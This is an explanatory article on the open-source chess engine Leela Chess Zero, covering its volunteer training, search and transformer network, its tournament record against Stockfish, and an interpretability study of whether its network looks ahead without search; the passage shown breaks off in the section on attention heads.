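# Leela Chess Zero: the volunteer-trained chess engine and the evidence that its network looks ahead

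## What is Leela Chess Zero, and how did volunteers reproduce AlphaZero's method?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0 for short) is a free, open-source chess engine, a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Its neural network evaluates positions, and its search procedure uses those evaluations to explore possible continuations. Volunteers supply the computing power for training by having the engine play against itself on their own machines. The programmer Gary Linscott announced the project on 9 January 2018, with the aim of reproducing AlphaZero, a game-playing system that the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind had described a month earlier. The engine has since won the Top Chess Engine Championship twice, and its developers have replaced the first network design with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Anyone can download the networks, and researchers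 have used them to study how such a network chooses a move, including whether it works out future moves when it plays without search.

### Chess engines before and after AlphaZero

In 2017 the strongest chess engines evaluated positions using rules that people had written. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, used Stockfish as its example, an open-source engine that had won the championship in 2016. Stockfish described a position by features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, gave each feature a weight, and added up the result. The sum is reliable only in quiet positions, so a small extra search first played out any pending captures and checks. The main search, called alpha-beta search, assumed that each side picks its best reply and skipped every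 line it could prove to be worse than one already found. Many other rules of thumb determined which lines to extend or cut short. An opening book supplied the first moves, and tablebases, which are exhaustively computed tables of endgames, gave perfect play once six or sometimes seven pieces remained.

AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, a neural network with random weights and a general-purpose search. It trained for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself. It then lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

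Chess players argued a good deal about the conditions of that match, such as the fixed minute per move. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reported a longer match of 1,000 games, with three hours per game and 15 seconds added per move. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also beat a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. These results resolved most complaints about the conditions, but they all still came from DeepMind. The company never released the engine, so nobody outside could play against it, choose its opponents or examine its network.

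### From a Go program to a chess project

Computing power was the main obstacle to an independent copy. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, the author of the chess program Sjeng, had already estimated the computing time needed to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for the board game Go. Pascutto rebuilt the network, timed it on a high-end consumer graphics card, and reported the results in *Zero performance* (Pascutto, 2017), a message to a mailing list for Go programmers. One move of a training game took 9.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds at DeepMind. A single card would need about 1,700 years to play 29 million games of 200 moves each. Pascutto hoped for 10 volunteers, or 80 with luck, but the games would still take about 170 years with 10 and about 20 years with 80.

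According to the replies, a smaller network would cut this figure by a factor of about eight, and searching 400 positions per move instead of 1,600 would cut it by another factor of four. Pascutto added that nothing would be lost by starting small if the volunteers kept all their games, because they could later train a bigger network on them. He then launched Leela Zero, a public distributed project for Go.

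A user named benediamond made a first, non-working chess version of Leela Zero. Linscott, a Stockfish developer, finished it and wrote the software that connects the volunteers, as he told Albert Silver in the ChessBase article *Leela Chess Zero* (2018). He had already built a similar system, Fishtest, through which volunteers test changes to Stockfish. He announced the project on the TalkChess forum in *Announcing lczero* (2018), before the training server existed. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Folkert Huizinga took charge of training, and a team around Alexander Lyashuk soon rewrote the program for speed and renamed it Lc0.

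An early question was whether to train the network from scratch. In the announcement thread, Pascutto listed obvious shortcuts, such as training first on Stockfish's games or giving the network Stockfish's evaluation as an input. For Go, he had followed DeepMind in starting from random weights to avoid endless discussions about which improvements to adopt, not because he thought it was the best method. A distributed project cannot repeat its whole training run for every proposed improvement. Linscott agreed that training on existing games would be a sensible check of the code, but Leela's main training runs started from random weights, like AlphaZero's.

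### How the engine chooses a move

For any position, the network returns a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each legal move. The value is the expected result for the side to move, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. AlphaZero's network gave the value as one number, while Leela's gives separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. In the simplest case, the search calculates the value by subtracting the probability of a loss from the probability of a win, as Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains. Leela's network also estimates how many moves the game has left.

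Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to choose a move. It builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. For each move, the tree stores the policy's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions the search has reached through that move. Each visit starts at the root and follows the highest-scoring moves until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network then estimates the position's value and assigns P to each move available there. If the game is over, the value comes from the result instead. The search carries the value back to the root, adding one to N and updating Q for each move on the path. It reverses the value's sign at every step because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

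The score that decides which move to follow is

Q + c × P × √N_parent / (1 + N)

where N_parent is the number of visits to the position from which the move starts and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability and which have had few visits. A larger c means more exploration.

In this example, c = 1.5 and the position has 24 visits. Move A has P = 0.6, Q = 0.10 and N = 20, so it scores 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 4.90 / 21, or about 0.31. Move B has P = 0.1, Q = 0.30 and N = 4, so it scores 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 4.90 / 5, or about 0.45. Thirty other moves share the remaining 0.3 of the probability equally and have no visits. Each scores about 0.07 if the search counts an unvisited move as a draw. The search therefore explores B next, although the policy gives A six times the probability. If the Q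 values of A and B did not change, B would receive the next twelve visits before the search returned to A.

When the search stops, the engine plays the move with the most visits. After 24 visits, that would still be A. B has a higher average, but four visits are too few to make that average reliable.

With a bad policy, this search can miss a simple threat. In one of the first training games, White walked the king up the board and Black's pawn gave checkmate on the next move. A forum reader asked whether the program looked only one move ahead. Linscott answered that each search covered 800 positions, but that it might never try the mating move if the network gave it a low probability. With a good policy, the same selectivity helps, because the search can use its few positions on lines that matter. Silver and colleagues suggested that the method also suits neural networks because averaging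 many evaluations lets the network's errors cancel out, whereas alpha-beta search can carry the largest error to the root.

### How self-play trains the network

A network with random weights plays nearly random moves, but every game still ends in a win, loss or draw under the rules. This result is the first real information about chess that the network receives. Training uses it as the value target for every position in the game, and uses the share of search visits each move received as the policy target.

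In the example above, the visit counts of 20 and 4 give a target of 0.83 for move A, 0.17 for move B and zero for the rest. The policy had assigned 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so training would raise the probabilities of A and B and lower those of the other moves. A longer search from the same position can produce a different target. After the twelve further visits to B, the target would be 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B.

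Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a single number for the distance between outputs and targets. AlphaZero's loss, for one position, is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result, v is the predicted value, π is each move's share of the search's visits, and p is the probability the policy gives each move. The last term, where θ is the weights and k is a constant, discourages large weights. If the network predicted 0.2 and the side to move went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second term is 0.81 for the example's policy and would fall to its minimum of 0.45 if the policy matched the target exactly.

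The improved policy then guides the next searches, and their visit counts become the next targets. To keep the games varied, AlphaZero added noise to the policy at the root and chose moves in its training games at random, in proportion to their visit counts. AlphaGo Zero had used a new network only after it beat the old one by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights. Leela's loop in October 2018 was much the same. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 training* (2018) describes batches of 32,000 games in the main run at the time, with a new network after each batch.

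Developers measure progress on the Elo scale, where a lead of d points predicts an average score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a point. In January 2018 Linscott reported that a network trained overnight had beaten the previous best by 49 wins to 13, with 38 draws, which is a score of 68%, or a lead of about 131 points. Such gains are weak evidence of strength against other opponents. In the autumn of 2018 the project's self-play rating fell markedly over about 300 successive networks, while results against other engines stayed level or improved. The project advised contributors to ignore short-term changes in the self-play rating.

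### The volunteer system

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, known as TPUs, to generate AlphaZero's training games, but only 16, of a newer generation, to train the network on them. Because the games do not depend on one another, they can run on thousands of separate machines, and Leela's are generated on volunteers' computers.

A contributor installs a small program that downloads the latest network, runs the engine against itself and uploads the games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Overview*, a central server collects the games and passes them to training servers, which produce the next network and send it back for distribution. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), a study that used some of these networks, notes that this arrangement removes the need for a large computing cluster in one place. The project also publishes its finished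 networks and checkpoints from training, giving outsiders access that DeepMind had not provided.

The project has depended heavily on a few people for its games. In a call for contributors, Leela Chess Zero (2018) reported about 150 participants in October of that year, down from a peak of 500 or 600, and about 600,000 games a day. Two contributors with data-centre hardware had at times provided one or two million games a day, but neither was contributing at the time.

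By June 2025 the project had accumulated over 2.5 billion games and was adding about a million a day. That total is some 57 times the 44 million games AlphaZero needed for chess, though it covers many training runs, not one network. AlphaZero produced its games in nine hours, more than a hundred times the volunteers' rate. According to *Road to Perfection* (2021), a study of Leela's endgame play, the engine passed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020.

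### What the project copied and what it changed

The 2017 paper left gaps that the volunteers had to fill by trial and error. Linscott told Albert Silver in April 2018 that chess had required a critical change, not mentioned in DeepMind's paper, to the policy part of the network. The full paper of December 2018 came with pseudocode, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) lists what the developers took from it.

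The developers read AlphaZero's constant c as 2.4. Their own recent runs had used 5.0, and an earlier run had used a value they judged too low. AlphaZero also chose moves with some randomness only for each side's first 15 moves, then always played the most visited move. Leela had kept some randomness throughout its training games, and the developers blamed this for its poor endgames.

The paper also seemed to settle how to score a move that has no visits and therefore no average value. But according to the 2019 post, AlphaZero treats such a move as a loss, while according to the later *Alphazero Primer*, it treats the move as a draw. Leela instead starts from the average value of the parent position and subtracts an amount that grows with the share of the policy already explored.

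After about ten days of experiments, the developers concluded that AlphaZero's settings were good. They also found that changing settings during a run made the results hard to interpret, a problem close to the one Pascutto had foreseen. By then the engine's best network was almost six months old, and contributors had begun to leave. The contributors returned once the team stopped experimenting and focused on producing a stronger network for the next tournament.

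The project also began using endgame tablebases, which AlphaZero had not used. A program now checks the training games against them and corrects the data where necessary, so the training includes some exact endgame knowledge and is no longer strictly "Zero".

The largest departure from AlphaZero's method is that, by November 2024, most of the networks in use had learned by supervised training on stored games from earlier runs instead of generating their own. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chessformer* that this is because generating games takes by far the most computation of any part of AlphaZero's method, as each position typically needs hundreds of network evaluations. They used games from an April 2024 run in which a transformer with about 100 million weights searched 600 positions per move, and kept only those played after its strength had levelled off.

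For *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) had trained a network of 243 million weights on stored games in the same way. The training used eight data-centre graphics processors and covered about 15 billion positions, counting repeats, roughly five times AlphaZero's total. In initial experiments, they found no loss of quality from using stored games instead of fresh ones. They also found that it hardly mattered whether the stored games came from a transformer or from an older convolutional network like AlphaZero's. They inferred that how strongly the network generating the games plays with search matters far more than its design.

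The project thus came to train its networks routinely on saved games, in line with Pascutto's 2017 remark about keeping them. Training on a fixed collection does not improve the games in it, so stronger data still requires new self-play. The training targets are the same as before, and the policy still learns to match the visit counts of a search. Training therefore rewards a network for producing in one evaluation the preferences that the search needed hundreds of evaluations to reach.

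## How strong has the engine become, and why did it change its network?

The longest public record of the engine's strength comes from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online competition between chess programs. Engines climb through divisions, and the top two in the premier division play a 100-game match, the superfinal. The organisers choose the openings, and each engine plays both sides of every opening so that an unbalanced opening favours neither engine.

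### From last place to two titles

Leela entered TCEC in April 2018, in season 12, and finished last in the lowest division. It lost 25 of its 28 games, drew two, and won one only because its opponent crashed. By February 2019 it had won three divisions in a row and was playing Stockfish in the season 14 superfinal, which it lost 50.5–49.5. In game 65 Leela had an endgame that tablebases show to be a win, but its search did not find the winning line, so the game was drawn after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. A win there would have tied the match if the other results had stayed the same.

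Leela then beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in season 15, the first superfinal victory for a neural-network engine. It beat Stockfish again in season 17, by 52.5–47.5, winning six of the last ten games. In season 16 it lost no games in the premier division but came third because it won only nine, while Stockfish and AllieStein, an engine that grew out of two Leela offshoots, won 14 each. In *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler judged Leela and Stockfish extremely close in strength, but thought Leela had more positions in which it could hurt Stockfish when playing White.

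### Stockfish adopts a neural network

Stockfish was still using its hand-written evaluation when it regained the title in season 18, by 23 wins to 16 according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*. For season 19 its developers added an "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE, a small network that scores the positions at the ends of the lines in the conventional alpha-beta search. One move changes only a few pieces, so the program adjusts its previous calculation instead of starting again. This gave Stockfish a learned evaluation while still letting it examine far more positions than Leela.

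Stockfish won the season 19 superfinal 54.5–45.5. Sadler reported that the scores were level as late as game 51, after which the openings became more unbalanced and Stockfish converted its advantages more often. The margin was nine points, compared with seven in season 18, so the two matches are weak evidence of how much NNUE contributed.

Leela also helped to train its rival, Stockfish. In 2021 the Stockfish team announced that the network in Stockfish 14 had been trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. Against its predecessor, the new version won four times as many game pairs as it lost, though a larger network design also contributed to the improvement. Linscott, who had announced Leela, helped to start the project that produced the new training software.

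Leela has not won a superfinal since season 17. The scores below include those in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* (2026).

| Season | Dates | Leela–Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Nov 2018–Feb 2019 | 49.5–50.5 |
| 15 | Mar–May 2019 | 53.5–46.5 |
| 17 | Jan–Apr 2020 | 52.5–47.5 |
| 18 | May–Jul 2020 | 46.5–53.5 |
| 19 | Aug–Oct 2020 | 45.5–54.5 |
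| 20 | Dec 2020–Feb 2021 | 47–53 |
| 21 | May–Aug 2021 | 44–56 |
| 23 | Aug–Nov 2022 | 41.5–58.5 |
| 24 | Feb–Apr 2023 | 48–52 |
| 25 | Aug–Oct 2023 | 48–52 |
| 26 | May–Jun 2024 | 43–57 |
| 27 | Oct 2024–Jan 2025 | 41.5–58.5 |
| 28 | Jun–Sep 2025 | 42.5–57.5 |

Leela's defeats since season 19 correspond to deficits of 14 to 60 Elo points. It came closest in seasons 24 and 25, winning 5 game pairs and losing 9 in each, after winning 2 of the 50 pairs and losing 19 in season 23. The gap widened again after season 25.

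Leela has beaten Stockfish to the title in TCEC's other events. It won Cup 11, a knockout for 32 engines, by 8.5–7.5 in the 2023 final. It also won Swiss 6 and Swiss 7, each with about 40 entrants. A one-point win over 16 games is weaker evidence of strength than the result of a 100-game match, and Swiss standings also depend on results against much weaker engines. Stockfish beat Leela in the next five cup finals, twice by a single point, and won the next two Swiss events with Leela second.

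### The standing in 2026

Leela reached the season 28 superfinal only by beating a newcomer, Integral, in the last game of the premier division, as Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday* reported. It missed the season 29 superfinal, scoring 31 points from 56 games to Stockfish's 35 and Reckless's 34, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Reckless, which had first applied to enter TCEC in August 2024, then lost the superfinal to Stockfish 59–41.

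On the TalkChess forum, one user noted that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in that division. Eight games are too few to show that the two are equal, but the even score means that Leela fell behind Stockfish in its games against the other six engines. It took 27 points from those 48 games, while Stockfish took 31 from the same opponents. Leela had also lost its place in season 16 because it won too few games against weaker engines.

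*TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) compares Reckless's 41 points with Leela's scores in seasons 23 to 28, which were all higher. But Leela faced earlier versions of Stockfish, so the comparison cannot show which challenger is stronger. Leela did worse in the latest Chess.com Computer Chess Championship, held in 2025 and 2026, finishing fifth at blitz and rapid and ninth at bullet, the fastest time control.

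These results suggest that Leela is the strongest engine of AlphaZero's kind, in which a large network guides a Monte Carlo tree search. No other engine of that kind has finished above it in TCEC's premier division since AllieStein in 2019. The results do not support calling Leela the "strongest neural engine", because other top engines use neural networks too. Stockfish has used one since 2020, and Komodo and Igel had also adopted NNUE by season 20, according to Sadler in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Leela's ranking also depends partly on hardware, since it needs graphics processors and Stockfish runs on ordinary processors.

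### Why convolutions suit chess badly

While Stockfish was adopting a small network, Leela's developers were looking for a better large one. Their first networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's. A convolutional layer updates its description of each square using the squares next to it. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven layers to reach a1, although a bishop can cross that diagonal in one move. The developers found that these networks often missed ideas involving distant squares, such as several pieces lined up behind one another.

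AlphaZero had inherited the design from Go, where such long-range interactions matter much less. A deep convolutional network can still carry information across the board, but it must use some of its layers just to do that. Monroe and colleagues tested one with 40 blocks of layers.

### How the transformer works

In a transformer, any square can receive information from any other in a single layer. Leela's transformer represents each of the 64 squares by a token, which is a list of numbers. Each token initially records which piece is on its square now and which was there in the previous seven positions, along with facts about the whole position, such as castling rights. The BT4 network converts each token into 1,024 numbers and passes all 64 tokens through 15 layers.

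Each layer first moves information between squares by attention, then processes each square separately with a small feed-forward network. Each stage adds its results to the square's existing numbers and rescales the sum. Researchers call these running totals the residual stream. Later layers can use what earlier layers added, and an experimenter can read or change the numbers for one square at one layer.

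An attention head calculates three vectors for each square: a query q, a key k and a message m. (The usual name for the message is "value", but it has nothing to do with the value of a position.) For receiving square i and sending square j, the head calculates

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + b_ij

where d is the length of the query and b_ij is a positional bias. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

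a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

Square i then receives the sum of all the messages, each multiplied by its weight. BT4 has 32 heads in every layer, so it can combine 32 such patterns at once.

Suppose that an attention head gathers information for a square with a rook on it, and that it draws on only three squares. The first holds an important piece but is off the rook's lines, with a query-key score of 2 and a bias of −2. The second holds an important piece on one of the rook's lines, with a score of 2 and a bias of +2. The third is an empty square on a line, with a score of 0 and a bias of +2. The totals are 0, 4 and 2, which give weights of about 2%, 87% and 12%, so most of the information comes from the piece that the rook might capture.

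The bias matters because attention alone doesn't account for how squares relate on the board. Language models often give less weight to distant words, but distance is a poor guide in chess, where opposite corners share a diagonal. The developers first gave each head a fixed, learned bias for every pair of squares. They estimate that this made a network play as if it were 50% larger, with almost no loss of speed.

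A fixed bias cannot adjust to the position, however. Distant squares matter less when pawns block the lines between them. The developers' solution, smolgen, calculates the biases afresh for each position:

1. It compresses each square's token to 32 numbers and joins them into one list of 2,048.
2. It reduces that list to 256 numbers that summarise the whole board.
3. From this summary it produces 256 numbers for each head.
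4. It uses these numbers to mix 256 learned templates, shared by the whole network, into a 64-by-64 table of biases.

Smolgen made networks play as if they were another 50% larger, but slowed them by 10%. Monroe and colleagues now call the method Geometric Attention Bias. In one attention head they examined, the biases covered many kinds of piece movement early in the game and shifted towards king moves in the endgame.

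Many heads have patterns that a chess player can recognise. Most follow the moves of one type of piece, and some pick out the opponent's pieces that can move to a given square. The network learned these patterns in training, and they are not exact rules. In one position, a head in layer 10 treated a knight on d4 as able to reach f6, which is not a knight's move away. The Lc0 project suggested that the head responds to the right type of piece at any knight's, bishop's or rook's distance, even if the piece can't move that way.

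The policy output also scores pairs of squares. The network turns each square's final token into two vectors, one for the square as a starting point and one for it as a destination. A move's score is the product of the starting square's first vector and the destination square's second vector. Castling counts as a two-square king move, and promotions receive an extra term for the choice of piece. The network then converts the scores of the legal moves into probabilities.

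### What the change gained

The Lc0 project compared four generations of transformers with T78, its strongest convolutional network. Each network played the move with the highest policy probability, without search.

| Network | Date | Parameters (millions) | Operations per position (billions) | Elo relative to T78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | Dec 2021 | 194.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| BT1 | Aug 2022 | 92 | 5.6 | +13 |
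| BT2 | Mar 2023 | 82 | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3 | Oct 2023 | 105.5 | 4.2 | +179 |
| BT4 | Feb 2024 | 191.3 | 7.6 | +270 |

BT1 matched T78 with less than half the computation. BT2 added smolgen, more layers and more heads, so its 110-point gain over BT1 can't be attributed to smolgen alone. BT3 doubled the number of heads and gave every square information about the whole board at the start. BT4 was nearly twice as large as BT3.

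Monroe and colleagues later isolated the effect of the positional bias by training small networks that differed only in how they encoded position. The network with Geometric Attention Bias rated 83 Elo above one that only learned a label for each square, and 43 Elo above one with fixed biases that depended on the displacement between squares. A version with about a third fewer parameters played about as well as the network that only learned labels.

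They also compared a 191-million-parameter transformer, the same size as BT4, with a convolutional network of 195 million parameters. Using the policy alone, the transformer had a rating of 2374 and solved 93.5% of a set of puzzles, while the convolutional network had a rating of 2096 and solved 82.1%. The 278-point lead gives the transformer an expected score of about 83% in games against the convolutional network.

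With search, the transformer's lead fell by more than half, probably because search can correct some of a weaker network's mistakes. The team ran 2,000 games at each of three time limits, and the transformer led by 112, 111 and 105 Elo. That was still a large lead, since 14 months of development had added about 46 Elo between Stockfish 16 and 17 in similar tests.

Despite the gain, Lc0 did not win back the TCEC title, because Stockfish and other rivals were improving too. Lc0 won Cup 11 and the two Swiss events with transformer networks, though these were weaker than the one in this comparison. Lc0's *Best Networks* lists a version of BT4 as the network the project enters in competitions.

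### How strong is the network without search?

In some positions, a single evaluation by the network is more accurate than a very long conventional search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a drawn game in which Leela built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent cannot break. The 243-million-parameter network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated the position as clearly winning for itself, and it continued to do so for more than 100 moves. This is one selected example, and Stockfish's overall results show that such cases do not decide most games.

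DeepMind tested play without search on a larger scale. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances of every legal move. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. Their program evaluates each legal move with the transformer and plays the one with the highest predicted winning chances.

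This program reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It also had some help from search. When it predicted winning chances above 99% for all five of its best moves, it checked them with Stockfish and played Stockfish's choice, because it otherwise tended to switch between different ways of winning.

Monroe and colleagues measured their network against this program, fixing its rating at 2299:

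| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's transformer, policy only | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela's transformer, value of every move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| DeepMind's 270M transformer | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Leela's convolutional network, policy only | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |

Leela's policy played better with about one fifty-sixth of the computation, although it solved slightly fewer puzzles. The computation estimates assume 20 legal moves per position. Ruoss and colleagues put the average nearer 30, which would mean even more computation for the programs that evaluate every move.

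The comparison shows that Leela's network plays very well from a single evaluation. It does not show that self-play trains a network better than Stockfish does, because the networks also differ in design, and DeepMind was studying how much of a search a network can learn to imitate, not trying to build the strongest engine.

### Has Leela surpassed AlphaZero?

Leela and AlphaZero have never played a public match at full strength, but they have played each other in DeepMind's tests. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players, in which both engines searched 400 positions per move. Leela rated 2858 and AlphaZero 2470, a gap that predicts a score of about 90% for Leela. With the policy alone, Leela rated 2292 and AlphaZero 1777.

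The test let both engines search the same number of positions rather than giving them equal time. AlphaZero's network has only 27.6 million parameters, so AlphaZero could have searched more positions than Leela in the same time. Ruoss and colleagues describe Leela's network, T82, as convolutional, but its listed dimensions, including 24 heads, match those of the transformer BT3. If T82 needs about as much computation as BT3, each of its evaluations takes a little over twice as much as one of AlphaZero's. A search of 400 positions is also far smaller than either engine's searches in a full-length game.

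Other comparisons also favor the newer networks. Lc0 (2024) found that AlphaZero's published puzzle results were about the same as those of T30, an early Leela network of the same design, and that later networks did much better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* tested a transformer with only 6 million parameters, which reached a rating of 2105 without search, using about an eighth of the computation of AlphaZero's network.

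Results against Stockfish allow an indirect comparison of Leela and AlphaZero at longer time limits. AlphaZero's score in its 1,000-game match put it about 52 Elo ahead of Stockfish 8, from 2016. The Stockfish team put version 14 at least 400 Elo above version 7, also a top engine in 2016. Leela scored 44% against version 14 in season 21, which put it about 42 Elo behind. Hardware and openings differed too much for these figures to give Leela's exact lead over AlphaZero, but they would have to be wrong by hundreds of points for AlphaZero, as DeepMind described it, to be the stronger engine.

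## Does the network look ahead when it plays without search?

Leela's network solves the following puzzle in a single evaluation. Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White moves a knight to g6, giving check. The white queen covers g8, so Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. A person could find the knight move by working out the rook move that follows, or by recognising the arrangement of pieces from earlier games. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked which of these is closer to what the network does.

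### Look-ahead and internal search

A network might play well using only heuristics, or rules of thumb about the current position. For instance, it could learn to recognise a knight fork by its shape. But every hand-written program of similar strength has to examine future moves, as Jenner pointed out in a podcast interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*.

Under the study's narrow definition of "look-ahead", the network looks ahead if it represents specific moves that it is likely to make later and those representations influence the move it chooses now. In the example, a representation of rook to h4 would have to help the network choose knight to g6. Internal search is a stronger claim because it requires the network to compare several lines of play. A network could look ahead without searching by examining one promising line and, if it found a flaw, choosing a move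 that is usually safe.

Even look-ahead along one line could work in different ways. The network might start from the mate on h4 and find a move that prepares it, or it might go through possible first moves and work out what would follow each. The experiments do not distinguish between these procedures.

### The network and the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues studied T82-768x15x24h, the strongest network that the Leela project officially supported when they began. They describe BT3 and BT4 as newer and stronger. T82 is a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers. It represents each square with 768 numbers and has 24 attention heads per layer. They ran it without search, so each move came from one pass through the layers. A Lichess bot that plays this way with a slightly smaller Leela network has reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600.

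The original network receives the seven previous positions along with the current one. The experiments required slightly altered positions, for which this history would have been difficult to invent. The researchers tried several ways of filling it in. The choice usually made little difference to the output, but sometimes it made a large one for reasons they could not identify. They therefore fine-tuned the network, training it a little further until it behaved the same with or without a history. The new version matched the original at solving puzzles and in games between the two. The evidence that it also works the same way internally is weaker. Some attention heads that the researchers had already examined still seemed to do the same job.

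The puzzles came from Lichess, which generates them automatically from human games. In each one, only a single move keeps the player's advantage, and the database lists the principal variation, the best line for both sides. The study counts each side's turn as one move, so knight to g6 is the 1st move, the pawn capture is the 2nd and rook to h4 is the 3rd. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles of at least three moves and kept those that met three conditions:

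1. A much weaker Leela network, with only 390,000 parameters, gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line.
2. The main network gave at least 50% to every one of those moves.
3. The weaker network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

The first condition removes puzzles that simple patterns can probably solve. The second and third let the experimenters know which future move to look for. If the network failed a puzzle, it might be considering any of many wrong lines, and if the opponent had two good replies, the third move would depend on which one the opponent chose.

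About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the analyses for *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and obtained 23,601 puzzles with the same criteria. The selection favoured sacrifices. The 1st and 2nd moves end on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection. In the example, both moves end on g6.

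The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to improve the results, but early results did influence the decision to use a weaker network as a filter. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner explains that experiments on ordinary tactical puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects. The results became clearer once the researchers removed the easy puzzles. The averages they report therefore describe positions where look-ahead was especially likely to appear.

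### Patching the square of a future move

The policy scores a move using its starting square and its target square, where the piece lands, so the researchers guessed that the network might store information about a future move on that move's starting and target squares. Information about the 3rd move in the example would then be on d4 or h4.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They first ran the network on an altered version of the puzzle and recorded its internal numbers, called activations. They then ran it on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations for one square after one layer with those from the altered version. The remaining layers finished the calculation as usual. If the correct move became much less likely, the original activations contained information that the network needed and that differed between the two positions.

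What this test can detect depends on the altered position. With an unrelated position, many parts of the network would seem important because so much would differ. The researchers instead generated a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept a change only if it met these conditions:

- It cut the main network's probability for the original solution to below 10%.
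- It lowered the weaker network's log odds for that solution by no more than 0.2.
- It did not make the position much better for the player, which could have made some other move best for an obvious reason, such as a queen left open to capture.

From the remaining changes, they chose the one that altered the weaker network's policy least. Such a change should have little effect on simple heuristics but should affect look-ahead. In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the king on h8, so a piece there would block the rook's check.

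The study measures effects in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the network's probability for the correct move. A reduction of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50% to 13%, or one of 90% to 58%. The same reduction can therefore change the network's choice in some puzzles but not others.

In the example, patching has its largest effect at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in a middle layer and at g6 in a late layer. The effects at h6 and g6 are expected, because the two inputs differ only at h6 and the policy uses g6 to score the knight move. But nothing in the network's design requires h4 to matter.

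The same pattern appeared across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The researchers compared this with the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the two target squares. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 37%. The 3rd move's target square had more than three times the effect, even though choosing the strongest other square separately for each puzzle made the comparison demanding. The results were similar when the researchers measured the network's estimate of its winning chances instead of its policy.

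Inserting altered activations into an original run tests whether the network needs the original activations, not whether they are enough to produce the behaviour (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that such a result also does not show that the patched part is the only mechanism.

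Patching also does not show what the activations on h4 represent. They might represent the coming rook move or, as a commenter on Jenner's post suggested, facts about the square that a learned pattern uses, such as whether an enemy piece guards it. Jenner told Filan that these squares were unlikely to matter for merely heuristic reasons, because their average effect was much larger than that of the strongest other square.

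The researchers could not fully explain why the second move's squares had no comparable effect. The opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or hiding the best reply may not make the player's own move look any worse. They also do not know why the network seems to store its information mainly on target squares and not on the squares that pieces leave.

### Attention heads that connect the moves

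If h4 holds information about the rook move, that information has to reach g6 before the policy scores the knight move. To find out how it gets there, the researchers patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

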